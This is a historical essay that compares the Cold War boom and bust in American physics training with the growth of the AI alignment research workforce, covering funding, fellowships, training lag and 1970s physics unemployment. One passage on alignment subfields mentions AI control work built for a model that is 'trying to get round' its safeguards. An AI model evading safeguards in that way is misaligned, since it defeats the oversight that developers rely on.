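# Lessons from Cold War science training booms for growing the alignment research workforce

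## What were the Cold War training booms, and what is the alignment research pipeline?

Between 1945 and about 1970, the United States trained physicists and engineers faster than ever before. Federal agencies, especially the armed forces, paid for much of the training and, directly or through contractors, for many of the graduates' jobs. Around 1970, both funding and jobs shrank, and many people with new doctorates found no work in their field.

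Alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. The field is now expanding too. It is far smaller than postwar physics, its training programmes last months instead of years, and private donors and AI companies play much of the role the Pentagon once did. But like postwar physics, it depends on a few funders and on a widely shared belief that researchers are in short supply, so what happened to the physicists is at least worth studying closely.

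### American physics and engineering, 1945–1975

The US federal government played little part in university research before the Second World War. After the war it was by far the largest supporter of research on American campuses, the historian of physics David Kaiser told the Nuclear Museum in an interview. Radar and the atomic bomb had made physicists famous and persuaded military planners that the country would need more of them. The historian Peter Galison finds in *Physics between War and Peace* that the war changed every part of science funding.

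Most of the new money was military. In 1949, defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the funds for basic physics research at universities, according to a lecture by Kaiser (2020). That figure includes the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. In return, the armed forces hoped for new defence technology and for specialists whom government laboratories and contractors could hire, according to Jeff Hecht's short history, *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*. Officials began to call the national supply of trained scientists and engineers "scientific manpower". Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, compared it to rubber and tin, which a country at war has to stockpile and ration.

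From 1945, veterans with government support for their studies filled the lecture halls, and the number of physics doctorates awarded each year climbed until the early 1950s. President Eisenhower cut military research spending in 1953, and the number stayed roughly level for the rest of the decade. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Fear of falling behind led the US government to increase funding again, and in 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, a large programme of federal aid to education. Dozens of universities added doctoral programmes in physics, and the number of doctorates climbed again through the 1960s.

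Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, attributes the fall to a combination of setbacks that came at about the same time. Pentagon auditors doubted that basic research on campuses had repaid its cost. Opponents of the Vietnam War wanted the military out of the universities. The government, short of troops, began to withdraw draft deferments from undergraduates in 1967 and from graduate students two years later. Détente with the Soviet Union and the economic stagnation of the early 1970s brought further cuts to defence and education. In 1969 Congress also passed the Mansfield amendment, which, as Hecht recounts, barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct military application, though Congress later eased the rule.

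Physics jobs became scarce before the number of new doctorates fell. Employers outnumbered applicants at the American Institute of Physics' placement service into the mid-1960s. By 1968 applicants outnumbered jobs, and by 1971 the imbalance was far worse. Yet the number of physics doctorates awarded by American universities didn't peak until 1971, according to Kaiser, and doctorates in electrical engineering peaked the same year. Both numbers then fell, and by 1980 physics doctorates were far below their peak.

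### How a physicist trained, and who hired the graduates

Degrees fell several years after the jobs were lost, largely because training took so long. *Employment Outlook for Physicists*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics report by Norman Seltzer and Robert Cain, described the route as it stood in 1953. After a bachelor's degree, a doctorate took at least three years and usually longer. (At Harvard it took about five, by Kaiser's account.) Students took advanced courses, passed comprehensive examinations, showed a reading knowledge of two foreign languages, generally French and German, and wrote a dissertation of original research under a professor's supervision. Someone who finished in 1971 had probably started in about 1966, when employers were still looking for physicists.

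Engineers had a shorter road, since most of them stopped at the bachelor's degree.

Research grants made a student's income depend on the supervisor's project. After the war, for example, the Army Signal Corps gave Columbia University's radiation laboratory $250,000 a year for microwave research, which Hecht reports was enough for a staff of 20 and nearly as many graduate students. The same contract therefore paid for both research and training. It is harder to say how common such direct support was. Kaiser credits the Pentagon's campus funding with underwriting the education of nearly all physics graduate students after the war, but in a 1951 survey that Seltzer and Cain cite, only 1,180 of 4,971 graduate students held research assistantships. Another 1,118 were teaching assistants. Both can be true if much of the military's support reached students indirectly, through laboratories, equipment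 and professors' salaries. Some students also held fellowships, which in Cold War physics were grants for doctoral study.

According to Seltzer and Cain, about a third of all physicists worked in educational institutions, mainly colleges and universities. About 3,000 more worked for the federal government, over three-quarters of them in the Department of Defense. Most of the rest were in private industry, where telephone and broadcasting companies, instrument makers and electrical firms were among the largest employers. Physicists with doctorates were much more likely to work at universities, which employed close to 60% of those who answered a 1951 survey. The true share may have been lower, because the survey used the membership lists of physics societies, which included many college teachers. But *Industry supplants academia as career of choice* (Kaplan, 2007) also finds that most new physicists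 took academic posts from the 1940s through the 1980s.

Defence contractors competed for the same people. By 1962 aerospace companies in Southern California held a quarter of the nation's prime defence contracts, and Physics Today's *California dreamin'* describes how they courted young physicists and engineers with bold architecture, brilliant colleagues and the local way of life. University laboratories with Navy contracts, federal weapons laboratories and aircraft companies all relied on federal spending, which made them much less independent of one another than they might have seemed to a graduate with offers from all three. Seltzer and Cain had noted in 1953 that openings for physicists depended heavily on how much the government and industry spent on research and development.

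### Alignment research and the way into it

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a widely used introductory course, covers the main branches of alignment research. Some researchers develop training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Others build evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or conduct. AI control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get round them, and scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check.

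AI safety is a wider term that covers alignment research, AI security, and policy and governance work on the risks of AI. The boundary is unclear in practice. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its *AI safety technical research career review*, describes the technical work simply as finding ways to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, and several training programmes now teach policy or biosecurity alongside alignment. Most counts of people and money are for AI safety as a whole, so they overstate the size of alignment research to an unknown degree.

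A pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people become researchers in a field. The AI safety pipeline is recent. *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well* dates the start of its main recruitment phase to 2022, after a longer period in which a small community developed the arguments and the first institutions. Entrants often have a degree in computer science or mathematics, or come from a job in software.

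A typical route starts with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's course is free and online, and consists of 30 hours of readings and small-group discussions spread over six days or six weeks. The next step is a skills bootcamp. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs one in London for four to five weeks, in which participants build and train their own language model, practise reinforcement learning, write evaluations and finish with a week-long project. It covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend. Later programmes expect some of this groundwork. ML4Good, which runs shorter bootcamps, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course.

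The central stage is the fellowship, which in alignment is a paid, mentored research placement. It has little in common with the 1950s doctoral grants of the same name. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes the usual arrangement as a small team of fellows working under a senior scientist for about three months. It also lists part-time, unpaid online versions, which mainly help participants get a first research result. MATS, a nonprofit, runs the best-known programme, which places fellows in Berkeley and London for 12 weeks. It pays fellows $6,400 a month, provides housing and food, and gives those on technical projects up to $16,000 a month for computing. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from independent groups such as Redwood Research. Each fellow settles on a project with the mentor, writes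 a research plan, meets regularly with a research manager and presents a poster at the end. About three-quarters of fellows then stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2026).

Other fellowships differ mostly in length and sponsor. LASR Labs runs a 13-week fellowship in London with a stipend of £11,000. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week in the United States, and its fellows work on projects that match the company's research priorities.

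The first job may be on a safety team at an AI company, at a nonprofit such as the model evaluator METR, at a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at a university, often as a doctoral student. Some people skip the bootcamp, and some enter with a doctorate in another subject. Unlike physicists, people who take this route don't earn a degree from it. They apply for jobs with a paper, a reference and a network of colleagues.

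Philanthropy pays for much of the alignment research pipeline. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* names Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work and Longview Philanthropy as another grantmaker that supports training programmes and related projects. AI companies pay their own safety staff and, in Anthropic's case, their own fellows. Governments fund public institutes and some academic grants. Trainees pay little or nothing, as was true of many physics students after the war, so tuition fees don't limit the number of places, and funders decide how many people the field will train.

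### Stock, flow and training lag

The stock is the number of people working in a field at a given moment, and the flow is the number who enter or leave it each year. Analysts often measure the stock in full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two half-time workers count as one. Training lag is the time from when a person decides to enter the field to when they are ready for a job in it.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a field has a stock of 1,000 FTE researchers, 100 of them leave each year, and employers have money to add 100 posts a year. Employers then hire 200 people a year, and training programmes adjust to admit the same number. If funding then levels off, nobody loses a job, but employers need only replace the 100 who leave, so hiring immediately halves. If training takes five years, 1,000 people are already in training when this happens. They will compete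 for 500 openings over the next five years, and half of them will not get one, even if the programmes stop admitting people the day growth ends.

With a lag of one year, only 200 people are in training when the growth stops, and 100 of them don't find a post. The proportion is the same, but a fifth as many people are affected and the mistake becomes clear within a year.

Alignment is closer to the second case. The part-time course, the bootcamp and a 12-week fellowship take a little over five months in total. Waiting between application rounds adds more time (applications for the January 2027 MATS cohort closed in early September 2026), and an extension can add as much as a year. A realistic lag is therefore somewhere between half a year and two years. This estimate leaves out the degree or programming career that most entrants already have. Leaving these out is fair because people with such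 backgrounds can also work elsewhere, but it makes alignment training look quicker than it would be for someone starting from nothing.

### What the comparison has to go on

Few extended studies compare the Cold War booms with alignment research. *Industrializing a small field*, a short post from August 2026, draws on the history of American physics, but it covers the wartime mobilisation, when Vannevar Bush obtained money and authority from President Roosevelt and personally recruited a handful of senior academics to bring in the rest. It argues that AI safety funders should likewise seek out established researchers instead of waiting for applications. It does not discuss the collapse a generation later. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a longer work from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examines how other young fields grew, including bioethics.

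Much of the comparison is therefore inferred from two separate bodies of evidence, and the evidence on physics is better. Historians have had decades to work through its degree counts, placement records and archives. The evidence on alignment consists of surveys, estimates and a great deal of material from the training programmes themselves, which have an interest in attracting applicants and donors. The outcome for alignment is also still open.

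Three concerns need testing against this evidence: oversupply, career stability and research quality. The first is whether the programmes are training more researchers than employers can pay for, or would be if funding merely stopped growing. Career stability is a separate concern because a field can find a place for nearly every newcomer and still offer them little beyond a series of short grants. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* observes that much of the effort to build the field goes into expansion, and raises the question of whether people can sustain lives around the work. Research quality could suffer even with full employment and secure posts, if there are too many beginners for experienced researchers to supervise, or if newcomers crowd into the questions that are easiest to finish in three months.

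## How did the United States multiply its physicists and engineers?

Kaiser calculates that the annual number of American physics doctorates doubled about every 13 years between 1890 and 1941, more slowly than in chemistry, mathematics, history or English. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years, but from 1945 to 1951 the number doubled every 1.7 years. In that period, physics doctorates grew faster than those in any other subject, nearly twice as fast as in chemistry and 12% faster than in engineering and psychology, which came closest.

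A count that doubles every 1.7 years for six years rises more than elevenfold. Some of that rise was recovery, because many physics students had left during the war for the armed forces or weapons projects, and the count therefore started from an unusually low base. But growth soon went well beyond recovery. By the mid-1950s, American universities produced as many physics doctorates in two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

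Engineering doctorates grew almost as fast as physics doctorates in the first years after the war, although doctorates are a poor measure of the supply of engineers because engineers train for less time. The number of scientists and engineers with doctorates rose by 136%, from 45,000 in 1950 to 106,000 in 1963, while the American labour force grew by 17%.

Existing departments expanded, and many universities started doctoral programmes. The number of institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970, so new programmes mattered much more in the second half of the boom than in the first. Between 1945 and 1975, American universities awarded 124,000 bachelor's degrees and 24,000 doctorates in physics.

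Population growth explains little of this increase. The baby boomers did not reach college until 1964, and Kaiser points out in his lecture that the share of Americans aged 25 to 29, the usual age for doctoral study, was falling while the number of physics doctorates climbed. Immigration does not explain the degree counts either, although it did add researchers. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) recounts how the government brought thousands of scientists from Europe.

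### Military money and the first alarm

Before the war, American universities paid for research with student fees, contracts with local companies and gifts from foundations such as Rockefeller and Carnegie, according to *David Kaiser's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2014). The war replaced these sources with federal contracts. American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold over about 15 years, starting just before the war, according to work by the historian Paul Forman that Kaiser cites.

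Defence agencies provided 96% of the funds for academic physics in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation, a civilian source of funding for physicists, in 1950.

At the Atomic Energy Commission, money, machines and trainees were closely connected. According to *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), the commission's scientific advisers judged in 1948 that research required only one particle accelerator of a new, more powerful class, but the commission built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. An internal memo of July 1951 proposed building one accelerator for every five physicists who were able and eager to use one, since five made an effective team. This came to two accelerators a year for as long as the international situation stayed the same. Under this formula, the supply of physicists determined the number of machines, and each new machine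 was a reason to train more physicists. The commission also gained staff, as three-quarters of the new physics PhDs whose studies it had supported took jobs with it in 1953.

Officials justified the spending by pointing to a shortage, which few of their listeners seem to have doubted. Smyth (1951) argued in *Scientific Manpower* that the country did not have the scientists it needed. He had given the text as a speech in Cleveland in December 1950, twelve days after the president declared a national emergency over the Korean War. He asked his audience to plan for twenty years of tension, in which a major war might come at any time. He said several studies had measured the shortage, but he left out their statistics because "the lack is obvious even without statistics".

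Smyth did offer some evidence of a shortage. The country had trained almost no scientists between 1941 and 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors now employed as many physicists as the whole United States had in 1920. He added that anyone who had recently tried to hire a first-class senior scientist knew the problem. These are good reasons to believe there was a shortage in 1950, but they don't establish how large it was or when it would end, and Smyth himself estimated that a student who started training that year would need at least four years and perhaps ten or fifteen. As a quicker remedy, he proposed moving chemists out of the cosmetics industry and physicists out of television.

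Physics Today's *Scientific Manpower* reported that the National Manpower Council, a survey group that Eisenhower had set up at Columbia University, warned the White House that scientists "cannot be stockpiled like commodities against future shortages". The warning was reasonable, because a physicist needs a salary, a laboratory and something to work on every year, while rubber can be kept in a warehouse at little cost.

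### Draft deferments and other reasons to enrol

The Selective Service System, which ran the military draft, let students postpone being called up, and this gave young men a stronger reason to stay at university than any stipend. Kaiser describes deferment as a twenty-year policy by the time the government began to withdraw it in 1967. But scientists did not feel secure at the start. In October 1950, a few months into the Korean War, the draft was gathering momentum and no formal safeguard yet prevented the armed forces from wasting scientists' skills, according to Physics Today's *Scientific Manpower* (1950).

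Smyth thought draft deferment was the wrong principle because it looked like a privilege for bright boys, and he wanted an obligation instead. He proposed a student scientific corps, which undergraduates would join in their first year and belong to until they finished graduate school. Trained scientists of military age would then enter a civilian Scientific Service Corps, and a board answering to the president could send them to a laboratory, a university or the army. Students mostly got simple deferments instead, which kept them out of the army while they stayed enrolled.

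It is hard to tell how many people took up physics to get a draft deferment. According to Kaiser's lecture, deferments covered full-time students in general, so they help explain why graduate schools filled up but not why physics grew faster than history. The same is true of the GI Bill, which helped bring more than two million veterans into higher education. Physics also offered plentiful research money and jobs, and the profession was still famous for its wartime work. In a 1963 poll that Kaiser cites, Americans ranked nuclear physicist as the third most respected occupation, behind Supreme Court justice and physician.

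Although officials spoke of physicists as a scarce war material, recruitment ignored a lot of talent and drew on a narrower group than before the war. Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%. Black and other minority students were rare. In 1955 the head of Berkeley's physics department, one of the largest in the country, wrote that it had never had a black graduate student. In 1953 the Naval Academy advertised for a physics instructor who had to be white, male and an American citizen.

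### How the Soviet lead became "two to three times"

By the mid-1950s, American newspapers and officials were repeatedly warning that the Soviet Union graduated two to three times as many scientists and engineers each year as the United States. The figure came from careful work by two Russian émigrés trained as engineers, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard's Russian Research Center and Alexander Korol at MIT's Center for International Studies. The CIA secretly funded both centres, but the resulting books were publicly available. DeWitt published *Soviet Professional Manpower* in 1955 and a longer study in 1961, and Korol published *Soviet Education for Science and Technology* in 1957.

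DeWitt and Korol both warned against the "numbers game". A Soviet degree could be so narrow that a student might specialise in one of eleven branches of nonferrous metallurgy. A large fraction of engineers went into administration and did no research. DeWitt and Korol also suspected that institutes lowered their standards when they risked missing a quota in the five-year plan, although Kaiser considers the evidence for this patchy.

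Their most serious doubt was about extension and correspondence students, who made up a third of Soviet enrolment in 1955 and more than half by 1960. Many of these students had full-time jobs and never worked in a laboratory. They posted their homework to an instructor who might have 80 students to mark, even in a subject such as organic chemistry. Korol refused to print American and Soviet figures side by side. DeWitt printed them, but only after discussing the caveats at length, and added an appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of Soviet statistics.

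The famous number can be roughly reconstructed from the ratios on Kaiser's lecture slides. Among full-time students, the United States led the Soviet Union by three to one. Adding extension and correspondence students cut the American lead to four to three. But about 75% of Soviet students were in science and technology, compared with 25% of Americans. Multiplying the four-to-three ratio by those shares gives 100 Americans for every 225 Soviets, so the Soviet Union appeared to have 2.25 times as many people in technical subjects. The same calculation for full-time students alone gives a tie, assuming they were divided between subjects in the same proportions as everyone else, which may not be quite right. On these figures, the whole Soviet lead depended on extension and correspondence students, whose training DeWitt and Korol trusted least.

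The category was misleading too. Newspapers wrote of engineering and applied science, but the "two to three times" figure came from columns in DeWitt's tables that covered engineering, agriculture and health. Those columns included agronomists, nurses and dentists but excluded physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. When Kaiser replaced agriculture and health with science and mathematics, the Soviet advantage shrank by a factor of ten, to what he calls basically a tie in the lecture. In physics alone, DeWitt's tables showed a two-to-one American lead, which later assessments confirmed. Anyone who read the book could have worked out that the comparison was misleading.

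Newspapers and officials were publicizing DeWitt's findings on Soviet technical training before Sputnik. In November 1954, after DeWitt had previewed his findings in the journal *Science*, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Russia was overtaking the United States in training technicians. A year later, the *Washington Post* reported that "Red" technical graduates were double those in America. Officials from the CIA, the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission gave the ratio in speeches and testimony to Congress without DeWitt's caveats, and members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy repeated it. Newspapers then covered the speeches.

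Physicists used the satellite launch to press for more scientific training. I. I. Rabi, who according to Physics Today's *Eisenhower, Scientists, and Sputnik* chaired the government's Science Advisory Committee, met Eisenhower eleven days after the launch and urged him to use it as a pretext for training more scientists. Notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi, or at least some of his colleagues, did not believe there was a shortfall in numbers. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, wrote to colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. The physicist Hans Bethe kept the ratio in his radio talks even though he had pencilled questions on his typescripts about where it came from and how anyone had computed it.

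Kaiser writes that lobbying for physics was part of these men's job, and he does not accuse them of fraud. He compares the result to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm sustains growth that no checked estimate of need would justify. In their defence, Soviet training was expanding quickly, and a planner who worried about the trend had a reasonable case. But the planner would have had to start by admitting that the United States was ahead in physics, which would have made the case sound much less urgent in a congressional hearing.

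### The National Defense Education Act

Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958) on 2 September, less than eleven months after Sputnik. Its full title lists strengthening the national defence before improving education. The act provided about $1 billion, the first significant federal aid to education since the Morrill Act of 1862, which had helped states found public universities. It funded subjects that Congress considered relevant to defence: science, mathematics, engineering and area studies (the languages and societies of particular regions).

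Many of the act's supporters had wanted federal aid to education for its own sake. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* recounts that James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, later recalled educators and officials seizing on the public reaction to Sputnik to overcome long resistance to such aid. Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, treats the act as the culmination of nearly a century of development. The historian Barbara Clowse, whom Kaiser quotes, is harsher, saying its proponents were "willing to strain the evidence to establish a new policy". These accounts are compatible. Sputnik and the Soviet ratio explain why the act passed in 1958 with "defense" in its name, but its supporters had already wanted federal aid to education.

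In its first four years, the act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or about 1,750 a year. It also supported half a million undergraduates and gave grants to universities and states. Just before it passed, American universities were awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The number of new fellowships per year was 70% of that figure, and Kaiser concludes that the country's financial capacity to train graduate students in the physical sciences rose by that much overnight.

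This is better read as an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that every fellowship went to a student in those subjects. Some certainly went to other subjects, since area studies were eligible from the start. The title of the official history, *NDEA fellowships for college teaching, 1958-68* (Lindquist, 1971), also shows that the fellowships were meant to produce college teachers, whom every subject needed. By 1965 the government had opened the fellowships to several previously ineligible humanities fields (National Endowment for the Humanities, 2026), though that change may have come too late to affect the first 7,000. The exact share that went to science is unclear, but if it was half, the increase was 35%.

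The calculation also overstates the proportional increase because it compares people starting a doctorate with people finishing one. More students start than finish, so the existing system was already supporting more than 2,500 newcomers a year.

The National Science Foundation had been awarding graduate fellowships for years before the act, although Kaiser's lecture describes earlier federal fellowships as practically non-existent. The foundation chose 624 graduate fellows from about 3,000 applicants for 1952–53, according to Physics Today's *National Science Foundation* (1952). It made 557 awards the next year, and its *Education in the Sciences* (1953) states that the programme's purpose was to increase the supply of scientific manpower. The foundation's *Sixth Annual Report* (1956) lists 296 fellowships for 1956–57 for first-year students alone, including 74 in physics and astronomy and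 60 in engineering.

The foundation's programme expanded greatly after Sputnik. Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1961) reported that the foundation awarded nearly 3,600 fellowships in the spring of 1961, most of them for graduate study and about 17% for physics. That was half as many as the National Defense Education Act had financed in four years. The act is the most famous part of the response to Sputnik, but it may not have been the most important part for a physics student in 1961.

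Most federal agencies gave fellowships directly to students, who could take them to a famous department. Under the 1958 act, the government instead allotted blocks of fellowships to universities, which chose the students, according to the National Academies. A university with a new doctoral programme could therefore offer applicants money it would otherwise have struggled to find. This fits the near doubling in the number of institutions awarding physics doctorates during the 1960s, although research contracts and rising undergraduate numbers also encouraged that growth.

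Some of the federal money displaced other support. In 1965, Harvard decided to make its own graduate fellowships larger so they could compete with those under the act, which meant it could award fewer of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Fellowships for GSAS to Be Larger*. One university's example doesn't establish how common this was, but it illustrates why counting federal fellowships will tend to exaggerate the number of additional students.

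### Britain, Canada, Australia and the Soviet Union

Comparison with other countries helps show which parts of the American boom came from policy. Britain and Canada had worked with the United States on the atomic bomb, and their universities trained researchers in a similar way. Just after the war, physics doctorates in both countries rose very rapidly, and faster than doctorates in most other subjects. But in the decade after Sputnik, British physics doctorates doubled at exactly the same rate as doctorates in all subjects combined, and Canadian ones doubled nearly 20% more slowly than the general rate. Australia launched a nuclear power programme in the mid-1950s, but its advanced physics training grew little faster than its population.

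The Soviet Union was the closest match to the United States. The combined stock of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same rate in both countries for a quarter of a century. Between 1951 and 1974, the number of new physicists entering the Soviet labour force grew by 10.7% a year on average, doubling about every seven years. That was more than 1.5 times the rate for all Soviet scientists and 15% faster than for engineers.

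The first surge, up to about 1950, occurred in several of the wartime allies, and returning students and the prestige of wartime physics probably explain much of it. Only the superpowers had the second surge. British and Canadian students also read about Sputnik and could find physics just as interesting, but their governments did not rush comparable sums into training physicists. This comparison covers only a handful of countries, which differed in wealth as well as policy, but student interest and the ordinary growth of universities can't easily explain the difference on their own.

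### What the programme achieved by its own aims

The 1958 act's stated purpose was to secure "trained manpower of sufficient quality and quantity" for national defence. On quantity, the expansion as a whole succeeded. Between 1954 and 1970 the number of physicists employed in the United States grew 34% faster than the number of chemists and 22% faster than the number of mathematicians, by the government's own register of scientists. Employers wanted the graduates, too. At the American Institute of Physics' placement service in 1963, 449 students registered for 514 jobs. A programme that produces thousands of specialists and finds work for nearly all of them over almost two decades has done what its sponsors asked of it. (Quality is harder to judge, since classes and journals became very crowded.)

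The 1958 act's share of the credit is much less certain. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, an evaluation for the White House science office, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) concluded only that four parts of the act, including the fellowships, had contributed to general upward trends. That caution seems right because doctorates had grown fastest before the act, and several federal programmes expanded at once after 1958.

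The United States had been ahead of the Soviet Union in physics all along, so the programme did not close a gap. The officials who promoted it had no good way of knowing when they had trained enough people. DeWitt's ratio compared numbers of new graduates, and the Atomic Energy Commission's formula supplied accelerators for however many physicists wanted them. Neither showed how many physicists in total the country could use or would keep paying for.

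## What happened when the money stopped growing?

Federal spending on research and development across all disciplines declined for a decade after 1966. Adjusted for inflation, it did not return to its earlier peak until 1983, according to Mody's *Santa Barbara, physics, and the long 1970s* (2013), and the physical sciences and engineering bore most of the loss. Lee Grodzins, an MIT physicist who chaired an American Physical Society committee on its members' economic troubles, estimated that government support for physics first shrank in real terms in 1968. *More Physicists than Jobs in the USA* (1971), published in Europhysics News, summarised his report for European physicists, whose institutes were starting to receive job applications from America.

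*The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026) says the postwar funding boom came to a "crashing halt". That description fits hiring, which collapsed in about three years, better than budgets, which fell more gradually.

### Why the money fell

The Pentagon was the first to have doubts. Hecht writes that its auditors urged it to pay for work with a definite military mission. The Vietnam War strengthened their case, because budget watchers doubted that the country could afford both the war and ever more basic research. Spending on new research buildings stopped in early 1967. Members of Congress also complained that a few elite universities got too much of the money and other districts too little. Their complaint was about how the money was divided, but it can't have helped anyone trying to defend the total.

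Campus protests also led universities to separate from some of their military laboratories. Columbia gave up its Electronics Research Laboratory in 1967, Stanford split off the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT divested its Instrumentation Laboratory in 1972. All three continued as independent organisations, so these separations probably moved more jobs than they destroyed.

The end of draft deferments worked differently, since it removed a reason to be a student but did not directly change the number of jobs. In *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, Koch, the director of the American Institute of Physics, reported on the institute's survey of that year's new physics bachelors. Of those who answered, 37% went on to graduate study in physics and 12% went into military service. If anything, losing some of them to the military in 1970 reduced competition for jobs in the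 mid-1970s.

Support for physics had already begun to fall, and applicants already outnumbered advertised jobs, when Congress passed the Mansfield amendment in 1969, so the amendment could not have started the slump. It did make the Pentagon less likely to rescue the field, at least until Congress eased the rule. Détente and stagflation (high inflation combined with a weak economy) came later still, so they help explain why the job shortage lasted but not how it began.

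### Cuts and slower growth

By Grodzins's figures, the number of employed physicists with doctorates grew by about 8% in 1967. American universities did not train enough people to fill the posts, and a net 160 came from abroad or other disciplines. In 1970, about 1,500 people received physics doctorates, but deaths and retirements opened about 200 positions and growth added no more than 100.

So the profession had stopped growing in 1970 but had not shrunk. For new graduates, this was nearly as bad as shrinking. Even without any cuts, the 1,500 newcomers would have had only the 200 or so vacancies from death and retirement, plus any posts vacated by people leaving the field. Most of their difficulty therefore came from the end of growth. The funding cuts were one reason growth ended, and they also put people in temporary posts out of work.

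Koch used the term "leverage" to describe how a small percentage change in research funding could produce a large percentage change in the job prospects of new PhDs. This is probably because laboratories pay their existing staff first and hire with what is left. Physicists were more exposed than most scientists because 55% of them worked mainly in research and development, much of it federally funded.

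Koch stressed that universities, federally supported laboratories and industry all stopped hiring at about the same time, so people could not find work by moving from one to another, as they usually did. Industry hired half as many new staff in 1970 as in 1968.

### Applicants and jobs at the placement service

The most quoted figures from the bust come from the American Institute of Physics' placement service, which registered job seekers and employers at meetings of the physics societies. Kaiser and Hecht both use its register. The table shows those counts alongside the unemployment rate for physicists, where available.

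| Year | Applicants | Jobs | Applicants per job | Physicists unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 449 | 514 | 0.9 | – |
| 1968 | nearly 1,000 | 253 | about 4 | 1.0% |
| 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 | 2.1–2.3% |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 | 3.9% |

The register's ratio of twenty applicants to every job doesn't show that 19 physicists in 20 were going to be out of work. Someone who signed up might already have had a post and wanted a better one, and an employer could fill a vacancy by writing to a professor instead of recruiting at a meeting. Grodzins estimated that about 2,000 positions were open to physicists with doctorates in 1970, including those that people vacated by moving. The 63 jobs listed at that April's meeting were about 3% of them.

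Employers also had less need to advertise at meetings once applications arrived unprompted. TIME's *Too Many Doctors* tells of David Ernst, a 26-year-old about to receive his doctorate from MIT, who failed to get a post in the four-man physics department of Heidelberg College in Ohio, which had received 361 inquiries. Many of those people had presumably written to other colleges too, so adding up inquiries across colleges would count them more than once.

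The counts are not strictly comparable with one another, since the 1968 figures come from the society's annual meeting and the 1970 figures from its April meeting. Still, the register showed early that the job market was worsening. Between 1968 and 1971, applicants per job rose about fivefold and unemployment about fourfold. The register is a reasonable measure of how quickly the market was changing, but a very poor measure of how many people had no work.

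### Unemployment and pay

Unemployment among physicists and astronomers rose from 1.0% in 1968 to 2.1% in early 1970, according to Barisch's *A parting look at the National Register* (1971). In April 1971 the National Science Foundation sent postcards to 313,000 scientists, including 36,000 physicists, and 85% replied. The survey found that 3.9% of physicists were unemployed (Physics Today, *NSF survey shows 3.9% of physicists are unemployed*), compared with 2.6% of all scientists. More than half of the unemployed scientists were physicists or chemists.

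These figures are minimums. The foundation counted anyone with a job as employed, so a physicist selling insurance was not counted as unemployed. It also surveyed only people who had answered its 1970 register, which included too few of the youngest scientists. Those who were unemployed had been out of work for seven months on average.

Doctorates gave some protection. *Staff changes at NSF Physics Section*, a January 1972 news page in Physics Today, put the unemployment rate for all physicists with PhDs at 1.8%. Among new physics PhDs, 5.0% were unemployed or underemployed, a higher share than among new PhDs in other sciences and engineering. Grodzins put unemployment alone among new PhDs at 4% in January 1971 and called it a disaster. He pointed out that students typically began looking six months before graduating, so those still without work that winter had been searching for about a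 year.

Unemployment was much higher than average in some groups. Among scientists of all disciplines, 5.2% of women were unemployed, compared with 2.3% of men. Noncitizens also had a higher rate than citizens.

Physicists' nominal pay kept rising. The median salary of physicists and astronomers was $15,900 in 1970, $1,900 more than two years earlier and $900 above the median for all scientists. Inflation would have offset a good part of that rise, but employers were evidently not cutting the wages of their existing staff. *A first look at the 1973 Register* (Porter, Barisch and Sears, 1974) found that salaries continued to increase into 1973 despite the tight market. By then unemployment had dropped considerably from its 1971 level, but it was still higher than in the mid-1960s.

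### Newcomers and established physicists

The 1971 survey found that 7.1% of physicists aged 25 to 29 were unemployed, compared with no more than 3.9% in any age group from 30 to 69. Yet Grodzins concluded that new PhDs were doing somewhat better than their experienced colleagues. About 3,000 physicists with doctorates looked for positions in 1970, roughly half of them new PhDs. About 1,100 of the new PhDs found a position they considered acceptable, compared with 900 of the experienced physicists.

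Both findings can be true because they concern different people. The survey covered all physicists, including those with only a bachelor's or master's degree, and most of the older ones had jobs and were not looking for another. Grodzins considered only PhDs who were looking for jobs. Tenured professors had the safest positions in the profession, but a 35-year-old whose contract had run out was probably worse off than a student.

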